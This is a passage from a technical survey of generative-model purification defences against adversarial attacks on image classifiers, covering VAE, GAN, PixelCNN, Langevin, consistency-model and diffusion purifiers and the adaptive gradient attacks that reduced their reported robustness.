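They recommend choosing the noise level using knowledge of the data or a less biased estimate of the likelihood, and using a more flexible q when the data are strongly curved or clustered. It is less clear how badly these errors affect image purifiers. Defense-VAE has 128 latent variables for MNIST, far more than the 8 to 11 dimensions expected for images of the digit 1, but the KL term may leave many of the variables unused.

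Even with both values correct, the model would still not stop an on-manifold attack, because it passes the same 96% along a direction with w = 0.5 in which natural images do vary.

### Attacks on the encoder

The encoder is a neural network, so it has adversarial examples of its own. Yang and colleagues' VAE classifier predicts the label from the latent variables with a linear layer. Without the correction, AutoAttack reduced the small version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.82% to 0.05%.

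An attacker can do this without a classifier. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, looked for the perturbation, within an ℓ2 limit, that most changes q(z|x). In one example with two latent variables, the encoder mapped almost indistinguishable perturbed copies of a single image to distant parts of the latent space, and their reconstructions looked very different.

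Kuzina and colleagues blame the encoder's approximation for this. A small change to the image should change the exact posterior only slightly, so the encoder has probably put z in a place where the exact posterior is low. Their repair keeps the trained VAE as it is and moves z to a more probable place by sampling from p(z|x), for which it needs only the product p(x|z)p(z). The sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats z as a ball rolling over a landscape of height

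U(z) = −log p(x|z) − log p(z)

The method starts from the encoder's z and repeats three steps:

1. Give the ball a random push.
2. Follow its motion for a fixed number of short steps, using the gradient of U.
3. Accept the new position with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated motion, or return to the old one.

The final z then goes to the decoder or a classifier. This method corrects the encoder's estimate of z and leaves the image unchanged, whereas Yang and colleagues change the image until the encoder encodes it correctly.

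Kuzina and colleagues prove a bound, the sum of three terms, on the distance between the distribution of the repaired z and the encoder's distribution for the clean image. The first term shrinks as the sampler runs longer. The second is the encoder's approximation error on the clean image. The third comes from the attack and shrinks faster than the square root of the perturbation's size.

That third part is small only for sufficiently small perturbations, and the noise level affects how small they have to be. In the linear VAE with w = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.5 (the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10) along the latent direction moves the exact posterior mean by 0.96, almost five times the posterior's standard deviation of 0.20. Even a perfect sampler would then draw from a posterior centred on the wrong latent value. Better inference can correct the encoder's mistakes, but it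 cannot remove a perturbation that the model represents as natural variation.

Kuzina and colleagues report that sampling consistently improved robustness for three kinds of VAE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, a coloured version of MNIST and CelebA. However, they assume that the attacker can use the encoder and classifier but not the sampling step. An attacker who knew about the sampling step could use the decoder alone to search directly for a perturbation that moves the exact posterior, so their results are not evidence of white-box robustness.

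## Searching a generative model for the nearest natural image

A purifier without an encoder avoids the encoder's mistakes. It needs only a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a way to search for the z whose image lies closest to the input:

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

The classifier then labels G(z*) instead of x. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, call this method invert-and-classify, a name they take from earlier work. It is the most literal version of the projection in the linear example. The generator's range, the set of all images it can produce, replaces the flat subspace, and the search replaces the matrix P. The matrix always returned the nearest point, but on a curved range the distance to x can have many local minima, so the search may stop at an image far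 from the nearest one.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). Training a GAN sets two networks against each other: the generator makes images from random z, and the other network learns to tell them from real ones. Samangouei and colleagues trained theirs on clean images only. The defence then works as follows:

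1. Draw R random starting values of z.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Keep the z with the smallest error.
4. Give G(z) to the classifier.

If the networks have enough capacity and training converges, the average distance from a clean image to the generator's range shrinks to zero. A perfect search would then return clean images almost unchanged, so the defence would not reduce accuracy on them.

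In practice, the results of the search depend heavily on its settings. The table shows accuracy on MNIST without an attack and under a single-step attack. The attacker computed the attack on a substitute classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Starts, R | Steps, L | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 100 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
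| 10 | 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With a single start, the search often got stuck, and almost 30% of clean digits received the wrong label. Extra starts improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Extra steps always helped on clean images, but too many reduced accuracy on attacked ones, because a longer search also reproduces some of the perturbation.

The main experiments ran 200 steps from each of 10 starts, or 2,000 generator evaluations per image, which took roughly 0.7 seconds on one GPU. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the starts can run in parallel.

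Samangouei and colleagues reported that four MNIST classifiers were 91.6% to 98.9% accurate under three white-box attacks with the defence, compared with 1.7% to 33.1% without it. On classifying CelebA faces as male or female, the defended classifiers were about 90% to 93% accurate under single-step attacks and 75% to 82% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Other results suggest gradient masking. On Fashion-MNIST, one classifier kept 87.9% accuracy under the white-box single-step attack but only 47.9% to 58.6% under the black-box version, which computes the same attack on a substitute model. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the low black-box scores to the large perturbation budget of 0.3, but the white-box attack had the same budget. They also presented the masking as an advantage, arguing that an attacker would have to pass gradients back through all L steps of the search.

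### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (2017) searches among images directly. Its generative model, PixelCNN, has no latent variables, and computes the probability of an image one pixel value at a time:

p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

For each value, the network takes the earlier values as input and outputs a probability for each of the 256 brightness levels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the defence as similar to MagNet, except that a single model acts as both detector and reformer.

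The purifier searches for the most probable image within a set ℓ∞ distance of the input. Trying every combination is impossible, so it works through the image in order. At each position, it picks the most probable brightness level within the allowed distance of the input's value, given the values it has already chosen. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 of these choices.

Choosing greedily can miss the most probable image. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the first is black with probability 0.6 and white with probability 0.4. If the first is black, ten values of the second are equally likely, while if the first is white, the second is white with probability 0.9. The greedy method chooses black first and ends at an image with probability 0.06, although the image with two white pixels has probability 0.36.

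The distance limit keeps the purifier from completely redrawing a clean image. If the limit is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the original image is always among the candidates. The purifier may still select another candidate, which can be as far from the original as the attacker's budget plus the purifier's limit, or 16/255 if each is 8/255.

PixelDefend's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, with an ordinary classifier.

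### What the 2018 attacks left

PixelDefend's designers, like those of Defense-GAN, thought differentiating through the whole purifier was impractical. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided this with BPDA and reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. The distance limit probably helped the attack because it keeps g(x) close to x, which is what BPDA assumes when it uses the identity to approximate g. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also reports that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

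Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first attacked the principle behind Defense-GAN by searching over z for an image G(z) that was close to a real digit but received a different label. They found such images, so adversarial examples exist in the generator's range. A perfect projection would return them unchanged, and accuracy would be 0%. The 55% accuracy that Defense-GAN kept on MNIST therefore does not mean that the principle works for half of all images.

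In practice, the search usually stops at a slightly different image, so an adversarial image that has barely crossed a class boundary can easily return to the correct side. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images.

The remaining 55% accuracy thus depends on errors in the search. A better search would preserve more of the adversarial images on the range, while a worse one would damage more clean images. The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been, because the identity can be a poor replacement for a projection, as in the linear example.

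An attacker could use a better replacement without differentiating through every step. If the search has converged close to the input, the derivative of G(z*) with respect to x is approximately

J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

where J is the Jacobian of G at z*. This matrix projects a perturbation onto the directions in which the range extends at that point, and computing it requires only the final z. It would be less accurate for a search that stopped early.

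### Searching for pairs of latent points

The attack on the range can also do without a real image. The attacker looks for two latent points z and z′ that make the classifier's outputs f(G(z)) and f(G(z′)) as different as possible while satisfying

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ε

Both images lie in the model's range, so a perfect projection changes neither. If the classifier labels them differently although they look like the same object, it has made a mistake that a better search can't fix. Morlock and Wang used this kind of attack against their VAEs.

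*The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), by Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, introduced the name invert-and-classify. Jang and colleagues cite it, along with the work of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, for the conclusion that these defences remain vulnerable. As a repair, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues propose adversarial training using the generative model. This training searches for harmful latent pairs and teaches the classifier to treat the two images from each pair alike, which makes it stable along the generative model's range. It therefore addresses the perturbations that a projection leaves in place, as manifold regularisation does in the linear example.

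The repair needs pairs whose images really belong to the same class. This is a problem if the generator also produces images halfway between two classes, because the correct label then has to change somewhere along the generator's range.

### Why a generator fills the gaps between classes

Most generators produce some images outside the data manifold, because they are continuous functions of z and draw z from a single Gaussian. Suppose z₃ produces a "3" and z₈ produces an "8". Moving along the straight line from z₃ to z₈ changes the image gradually. If clean 3s and clean 8s form separate pieces of the manifold, the image must leave one piece before it reaches the other, so the generator also produces images that belong to neither. Connecting ten separate digit classes takes at least nine such transitions, and more if some digits come in separate styles.

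Jang and colleagues state this as a theorem about probability densities. They suppose that each class has its own compact manifold, and that an observed image is a point on one of these plus random noise. For a threshold λ*, they consider the region where the density of the data is at least λ*. They first prove that this region contains every class manifold, and that each connected piece of it contains at most one, under three conditions:

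- The size and shape of the noise vary continuously along the manifold.
- The threshold λ* is at most ωλ. Here λ is a level that the noise density exceeds within some radius of its centre, and ω is the smallest probability that a random manifold point falls within that radius of a given one.
- Any two classes are more than 2δ* apart, where δ* is the largest distance at which the noise density still reaches λ*.

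In two dimensions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 and λ* = 0.01, δ* is about 0.21, so the classes must be more than 0.42 apart.

The theorem about generators assumes a continuous G whose input z comes from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians, and a data manifold with n_X pieces. If n_Z < n_X, the region where generated images have density at least λ* has a different number of pieces from the corresponding region for the data. Some point is therefore reasonably likely under the generator but unlikely under the data. With ten digit classes, each a separate piece, n_Z < n_X holds for any mixture of one to nine Gaussians.

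The theorem's statement about density seems to need a limit on how steep G can be. Suppose the data lie in two narrow clusters around −1 and 1, z is a standard Gaussian variable, and G(z) = tanh(100z). Only 0.44% of generated points fall between −0.5 and 0.5, and the density at the midpoint is 0.004. The region where the density exceeds a threshold of 0.01 therefore splits into two pieces, as it does for the data, even though G is continuous and z comes from a single Gaussian.

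This gap does little to help the defender, because invert-and-classify uses only the distance to the range, not probability. The range of tanh(100z) is the interval between −1 and 1, so a perfect search returns every point between the clusters unchanged, however rarely the generator would produce it. Penalising improbable z would not help either, since the midpoint comes from z = 0, the most probable value.

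### Class-aware latent variables

Jang and colleagues tested their argument on three artificial datasets of points in a plane: two crescents, three spirals and two circles. They compared a class-aware generative model, which had one Gaussian per class and used the labels in training, with a class-ignorant model that had one fewer Gaussian. In plots of the resulting densities, the class-ignorant models joined separate classes, while the class-aware models generally kept them apart.

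They then moved points 0.2 away from the manifold, at right angles to it, and measured how far from the original point the search ended.

| Dataset | Class-ignorant, mean error | Class-aware, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

The class-ignorant model left points several times further from the originals than the perturbation had. Some searches started on the wrong class's manifold and stayed there, while others crossed a bridge or stopped on one. The class-aware model started a search on each class's manifold, so its lower errors come partly from better starting points. When Jang and colleagues gave both models the same number of starts in another test, the class-aware model still produced class boundaries closer to those of an ideal projection.

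These experiments support the theorem's basic point but provide little evidence about robustness on images. Every perturbation was designed to leave the manifold, and no attacker tried to exploit the search. One Gaussian per class is also insufficient, because each class may have several pieces, and the classifier can make mistakes within a single piece. MAD-VAE, whose design drew partly on this theorem, was no more robust to the latent-pair attack than plain Defense-VAE.

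### Sampling instead of searching

Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the search for a nearest point with random movement towards more probable images. Their defence, MALADE, builds on a standard sampling method that repeats

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α∇log p(xₜ) + noise

where a denoising autoencoder supplies the score ∇log p(x). The image may end up anywhere in a probable region, so an attacker cannot steer it to a particular weak spot of the classifier.

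An image can also drift into the wrong class this way. In one example, ordinary sampling removed the perturbation that had made a "6" look like an "8" to the classifier, but turned the digit into a "5". MALADE therefore aims to follow an average of the scores for each class, weighted by how probable each class is for the current image. It estimates this average with a denoising autoencoder whose training also includes a classification loss.

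In theory, this average is no different from the ordinary score. Writing it out gives

Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(x|y) = Σ p(y|x) ∇p(x, y) / p(x, y) = ∇p(x) / p(x) = ∇log p(x)

where the sums run over all labels y, and the middle step uses p(y|x)/p(x, y) = 1/p(x). With exact probabilities, the class information cancels out. MALADE did clearly outperform ordinary sampling on MNIST, so the benefit probably came from the classification loss, which trains the autoencoder to move images to places where the classifier gives the correct label. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser worked in a similar way.

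The table gives each system's lowest accuracy under the attacks that Srinivasan and colleagues tried. Their strongest white-box attack on MALADE combined BPDA and EOT.

| Test | Ordinary classifier with MALADE | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box, ε = 0.3 | 82.5% | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, white-box, ε = 0.4 | 62.2% | 0.02% | 80.7% |
| MNIST, transferred, ε = 0.4 | 76.9% | 63.5% | 71.4% |
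| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0.5% | 32.9% | 33.9% |

On MNIST, at the perturbation budget of 0.3 used for adversarial training, MALADE did worse than adversarial training and slightly reduced accuracy when combined with it. At 0.4, MALADE appeared to help greatly. But the combined system's accuracy was 80.7% under the white-box attack and only 71.4% on examples transferred from another system, so the white-box attack was not finding the strongest perturbations. BPDA replaced the sampler with the identity, although each sampling step is a differentiable network calculation whose exact gradient an attacker could compute.

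On CIFAR-10, plain PGD reduced MALADE's accuracy to almost zero, and on Tiny ImageNet its accuracy was 0.26% at a budget of 4/255. Random movement therefore gave no useful protection for photographs unless the classifier was already robust.

### Latent search with consistency models

GANs are hard to search when the images are photographs. In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a modern GAN in their latent search and got only 45.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.7% using a consistency model. A consistency model learns to turn random noise into an image in one step, while a diffusion model takes many. The same noise always gives the same image, which makes a search over z practical.

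The defence, CMAP, starts from ten random latent vectors and adjusts them for 200 steps on CIFAR-10 to minimise

(average pixel error) − α · (structural similarity to the input) + β · (penalty on z)

Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The classifier labels the ten resulting images, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The search uses 2,000 generator evaluations per image, the same number as in Defense-GAN's main experiments.

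The penalty is necessary because the latent vector is as large as the image, with 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10. A GAN with a short latent vector can produce only a low-dimensional set of images, but a consistency model has no such restriction. Zhang and colleagues warn that too long a search may reproduce the adversarial image exactly. The penalty compares the mean and spread of the ten vectors with those of random noise, which stops them from all converging to the same solution. Reducing β to a fifth of its usual value raised clean accuracy to 91.5% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 74.6% to 65.1%.

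Zhang and colleagues report that CMAP had 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT and 78.7% under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture in their comparison had 66.0% and 63.4%. However, the attacks on CMAP used gradients from a substitute instead of from its latent search. The substitute was a diffusion process that starts at an intermediate noise level and removes the noise.

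With the budget doubled to 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 80.7%, slightly higher than before. The difference is within the sampling error for 500 test images, but a budget twice as large should have caused many more mistakes. The substitute gradients evidently did little to help AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for CMAP:

1. Run the defence on a clean image to find latent vectors that reproduce it.
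2. Continue the search with an extra term that rewards misclassification.
3. Pull the generated images back within the perturbation budget.
4. Count the attack as successful if any of the ten images still fools the system after purification.

This tailored attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68%. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, PGD with the substitute gradients was stronger than the tailored attack, reducing accuracy to 39.9% rather than 47%.

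The attack is weak in the second step because the extra term measures how the classifier labels the generated image before CMAP purifies that image again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's first attack on Defense-GAN had the same limitation. A stronger attack would include the defence's search in its loss, either by differentiating through the 200 steps or by estimating the derivative at the final latent vectors, and would average over random starts. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient attacks cannot easily reach the latent search, but this argument is about how hard adversarial examples are to find, and Samangouei and colleagues had made much the same argument for Defense-GAN. CMAP's 68% is therefore an upper limit from a fairly weak test, and is not good evidence that the method is more robust than adversarial training.

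## Diffusion models as purifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise at many noise levels, so it can purify an image without a latent search for the right one among everything a generator can produce. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To purify an existing image, a defender adds a moderate amount of noise and lets the model remove it.

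Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced this defence as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) notes that another group developed a very similar idea at the same time, and that others later applied the method to audio and three-dimensional data.

### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. Time t runs from 0, the original image, to 1, almost pure noise. DiffPure handles an input x in three steps:

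1. Add noise up to a chosen time t*, which gives x(t*) = √α · x + √(1−α) · ε. Here ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every pixel value, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
2. Work back to t = 0 in small steps, each of which computes xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ + βₜ · s(xₜ, t)) / √(1−βₜ) + √βₜ · z. Here s is the network's estimate of the score at that noise level, βₜ is a small noise rate and z is fresh noise.
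3. Give the result to the classifier.

The score term moves the image towards more probable images, as the ideal denoiser does. The first and second steps use random numbers, so the same input gives a different output each time. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs training on adversarial examples.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* = 0.1, which takes 100 reverse steps, and use a noise rate β that grows linearly with time. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give values for such a schedule, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, α is the product of the 100 values of 1 − β, or about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 per pixel value. With pixel values scaled to [−1, 1], an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the standard deviation of the noise is about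 five times the largest change the attack can make to any value.

The noise hides the attack less well than this comparison suggests. An attack can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in a coordinated pattern with an L2 norm of 3.5, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 along any single direction. After the noise is added, the attack still measures about ten standard deviations along its own direction, so the reverse process has to remove the pattern as unnatural.

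### Choosing the amount of noise

Gaussian data again show which patterns the reverse process removes. Suppose that natural images have mean zero and standard deviation s along one direction. From a formula that Nie and colleagues derive for this case, the purifier keeps a fraction

αs² / (αs² + 1 − α)

of the input's component in that direction. This is the ideal denoiser's factor with a noise variance of (1−α)/α. The table shows the fraction for several amounts of noise, using Lee and Kim's schedule.

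| Forward steps | Noise per pixel value | Kept, s = 1 | Kept, s = 0.25 | Kept, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.11 | 99% | 84% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 90% | 35% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.58 | 66% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.78 | 40% | 4% | 0.2% |

Like the ideal denoiser, the purifier shrinks natural content by the same fractions as a perturbation. With 100 steps, it removes nearly all of a perturbation in a direction with s = 0.05, but only a tenth of one in a direction with s = 1. With 300 steps, it removes more of the second perturbation, but also most of the information the classifier needs.

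A diffusion purifier replaces lost detail with new random detail, whereas a denoising autoencoder leaves the image blurred. Where s = 0.25, a clean image's component still has a spread of 0.25 after purification, although only 35% of the original component survives. The output can therefore look sharp and natural while differing from the input in ways that affect classification.

Experiments show the same trade-off. When Lee and Kim increased the number of forward steps from 30 to 300, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. The best t* also depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues needed more noise against attacks that shift pixels to new positions than against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks.

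### Two theoretical arguments

Nie and colleagues' main argument concerns the distributions of clean and attacked images. Call these distributions pₜ and qₜ after noise has been added up to time t. Their theorem gives

d/dt KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) = −½ β(t) · E‖∇log pₜ − ∇log qₜ‖²

where the average is over clean images with noise. The right side is never positive, so adding noise brings the two distributions closer together until they are the same.

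This does not guarantee correct labels, because the theorem compares whole populations of images. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and an attacker turns every cat into a typical dog and every dog into a typical cat. The clean and attacked distributions are then identical even without noise, but every label is wrong.

A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most the length of the attack plus two terms that grow with t*. In the worked setting with α ≈ 0.90, one of those terms is about 27 at 95% confidence, while the attack's length is 3.5. The bound is smallest when t* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing, so it explains why too much noise is harmful but does not show that any noise helps.

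A different argument comes from Bayes' rule. If the score is exact, the reverse process draws a clean image u with probability proportional to

p(u) · exp(−‖x(t*) − √α · u‖² / (2(1−α)))

where p is the density of natural images. The output is therefore a random natural image, and images close to the noised input are more likely. Kassis and colleagues, who credit the formula to earlier work, write it with x in place of the noised image, which leaves out the randomness of the first step.

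In the worked setting, the closeness factor typically favours the attacked image over the clean one by about 10²³. To compensate, the clean image must be more probable than the attacked one by at least that factor, which is only a factor of 1.017 for each of the 3,072 values. A random-looking perturbation can easily make an image that much less probable, but one that stays on the data manifold may not make it less probable at all, in which case the formula favours keeping the perturbation.

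### DiffPure's first results

Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images per dataset, because each attack step required 50 to 150 network evaluations. They used both the standard and randomised versions of AutoAttack, with EOT, and reported the lower accuracy. The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained network in their comparison that used no extra training data.

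| Dataset and classifier | Budget | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

DiffPure seemed strongest against attacks a defender had not prepared for. With a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10, it kept 70.0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 70.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, and 55.0% against attacks that shift pixels. A network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively.

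In a comparison of generative purifiers attacked with BPDA and EOT at 16/255, DiffPure kept 90.63% accuracy at detecting eyeglasses in photographs of faces, against 75.00% for the best GAN purifier and 0% for a VAE. However, BPDA turned out to be a poor attack on diffusion models, so this comparison favours DiffPure.

To run AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues needed gradients through all 100 reverse steps, but ordinary backpropagation used too much memory. They instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside a rerun of the purification process. Its memory use does not grow with the number of steps, but its gradients are only as accurate as the numerical solver.

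They argued that DiffPure did not mask gradients because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was less successful than the gradient attacks. This only rules out severe masking, because a gradient attack can outperform random search and still be much weaker than it would be with accurate gradients.

### Better gradients

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with ordinary differentiation through a shortened reverse process, which fits in memory because it removes the same total noise in fewer steps. The attacker uses the shortened process only to compute gradients, and the full process still purifies the final image. Their attack used 200 steps of PGD with 20 EOT samples per step.

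On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier kept 46.84% accuracy under this attack, compared with 74.38% when PGD used the adjoint method. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, it kept 51.13%. The best adversarially trained networks of these sizes kept 66.01% and 69.97%, so DiffPure had lost its lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 within a year, although the larger adversarially trained network had extra training data.

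The choice of attack mattered as well as the gradients. In these tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 17 points more than under PGD with EOT, and 81.45% under BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that diffusion purifiers make substantial, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity function that BPDA substitutes for them is a poor approximation. It works better for JPEG compression and simple smoothing, which leave most of the image unchanged.

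*ADBM* (2024) obtained a similar result, 45.83% for DiffPure, without shortening the process. It used gradient checkpointing to compute full gradients through 100 reverse steps, with the same numbers of PGD steps and EOT samples. The shortened process was therefore a good enough substitute for the full one in this attack.

*DiffAttack* (2023) tried to improve the attack's objective. It attributed the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. It added a separate loss at each reverse step to push the image off its usual path, so the gradient does not have to come entirely from the classifier's final output. In later tests with more accurate gradients, these extra losses helped little.

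### Randomness or projection

DiffPure may work by returning an image to the data manifold (the projection account) or mainly by stopping the attacker from finding the best direction for the perturbation (the randomness account). Results in Nie and colleagues' original paper support the randomness account. Making the reverse process deterministic lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.64% to 39.86%, even though the initial noise was still random.

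Better attacks reduced this gap. With PGD and EOT, Lee and Kim measured 44.77% accuracy for a random reverse process and 37.15% for a deterministic one at 100 forward steps. At 200 forward steps, the two were almost equal, at 50.43% and 51.29%. *ADBM* reported a gap of about five points. Poor gradients through the random process therefore probably caused much of the original 31-point gap.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested the randomness account more directly. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker knew which random numbers the purifier would draw, so the purifier was deterministic for that attacker. The experiments used two purifiers, one that drew random numbers in both the forward and reverse processes and one that drew them only in the forward process.

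When the attacker knew only the forward noise, the purifier with a deterministic reverse process lost almost all its robustness, while the fully random one kept a substantial part. It also lost most of its robustness once the attacker knew all the random numbers. The paper concludes that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness and can be weak at removing adversarial perturbations. Adversarially trained networks resist changes in every direction.

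The test gives the attacker information that a well-run system would keep secret, so it does not measure realistic robustness. But it shows that, for a given set of random numbers, there is usually a small perturbation that the purifier fails to remove. This is strong evidence that DiffPure does not reliably project images onto the right part of the data manifold.

Randomness can still give protection when the gradient differs between runs. Suppose the gradients from different runs share a common part with 30% of their length, and the rest points in a different direction each time. A small step along the common part raises the average loss by only 30% as much as an equally small step along one known run's gradient raises the loss in that run. Using more EOT samples locates the common part more accurately, but it cannot recover the rest, because no single perturbation suits every run. In the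 Gaussian example, every run has the same gradient, so randomness gives no protection.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives a third possibility. It mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely restored the response to the original clean image, and more often suppressed the perturbation or redirected it in a consistent direction. This suggests that purifiers do more than hide the best attack, but don't simply remove the perturbation and return the clean image.

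### Repeated runs and exact gradients

In *DiffHammer*, Wang and colleagues assumed that only some random purification paths are vulnerable to a given attack, and that gradients from the others mislead the attacker. Their attack therefore concentrated on the vulnerable paths. They also scored the defence by its worst result in ten runs.

Kassis and colleagues kept this scoring rule but found errors in the gradients of earlier work. In *DiffBreak*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and revised in February 2026, they identify several causes:

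- Attackers had averaged too few random runs, which made the gradients noisy.
- Rounding errors made the backward calculation use slightly different times from the forward one.
- Some code did not reproduce the same random numbers when recalculating intermediate images.
- Attacks on guided purifiers left out the influence of the original image on the guidance.
- The *DiffHammer* code used the shortened reverse process incorrectly.

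Their software computes exact gradients by checkpointing, using the same times and random numbers in the forward and backward passes. They tested DiffPure and GDMP, a guided version, on 256 test images per dataset. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. The plain attack in the first results column used PGD, while their version of the attack used AutoAttack.

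| Purifier and attack | Worst of ten, earlier code | Worst of ten, exact gradients | Vote of ten, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, plain gradient attack | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, plain gradient attack | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| GDMP, DiffAttack | 37.7% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
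| GDMP, DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

On ImageNet with perturbations of 4/255, DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 kept 12.11% accuracy when scored by the worst of eight runs and 29.69% when scored by a vote of eight.

Both the gradients and the scoring rule contributed to the lower figures. In a separate test with one run per image and only ten attack steps, exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%. Lee and Kim had measured 46.84% and 51.13% two years earlier, so exact gradients made little difference to the one-run result. The fall to 17.19% is therefore probably due in large part to counting an image as a failure if any of its ten runs failed, although that attack also ran for up to 100 steps.

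Kassis and colleagues list 89.06% clean accuracy beside the worst-of-ten results, but that figure probably comes from a single run. Clean accuracy under the worst-of-ten rule is probably closer to the 77% that Wang and colleagues measured for one diffusion purifier, so the attack itself would lower accuracy by around 60 points.

With a vote of ten, DiffPure keeps about 39%, so its randomness gives some real protection. The sampling error with 256 images is about three percentage points either way, and Kassis and colleagues report no error bars because of the computation required.

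They attribute the differences between attacks in the worst-of-ten results to random variation. This is plausible for most of them, but DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, seven points lower than the plain attack did. The gap is 18 of 256 images, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. On GDMP with a vote, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the plain attack. What DiffHammer adds to the plain attack may help against some purifiers and scoring rules and hurt against others.

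### The theorem in DiffBreak

Kassis and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why diffusion purification fails. Under this theorem, an adaptive attack optimises the parameters of the score network, which makes the purifier generate adversarial images. They describe the score network, rather than the classifier, as the attack's real target.

However, the attacker does not change any parameters. The theorem writes the network's parameters as θ(x) to express their "dependence" on the input x, but the trained weights are the same for every input. The network's output changes with x, as it does in any neural network. Treating this as a change in the parameters makes it look as though the attacker has taken control of the purifier.

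The proof itself establishes something more modest. It defines the attacker's objective as the average probability of a wrong label over all random runs:

Q(x) = E[Pr(wrong label | gᵣ(x))]

It then shows that averaging exact gradients over many runs gives a good estimate of the gradient of Q. The same identity justifies EOT and holds for any sufficiently smooth randomised purifier.

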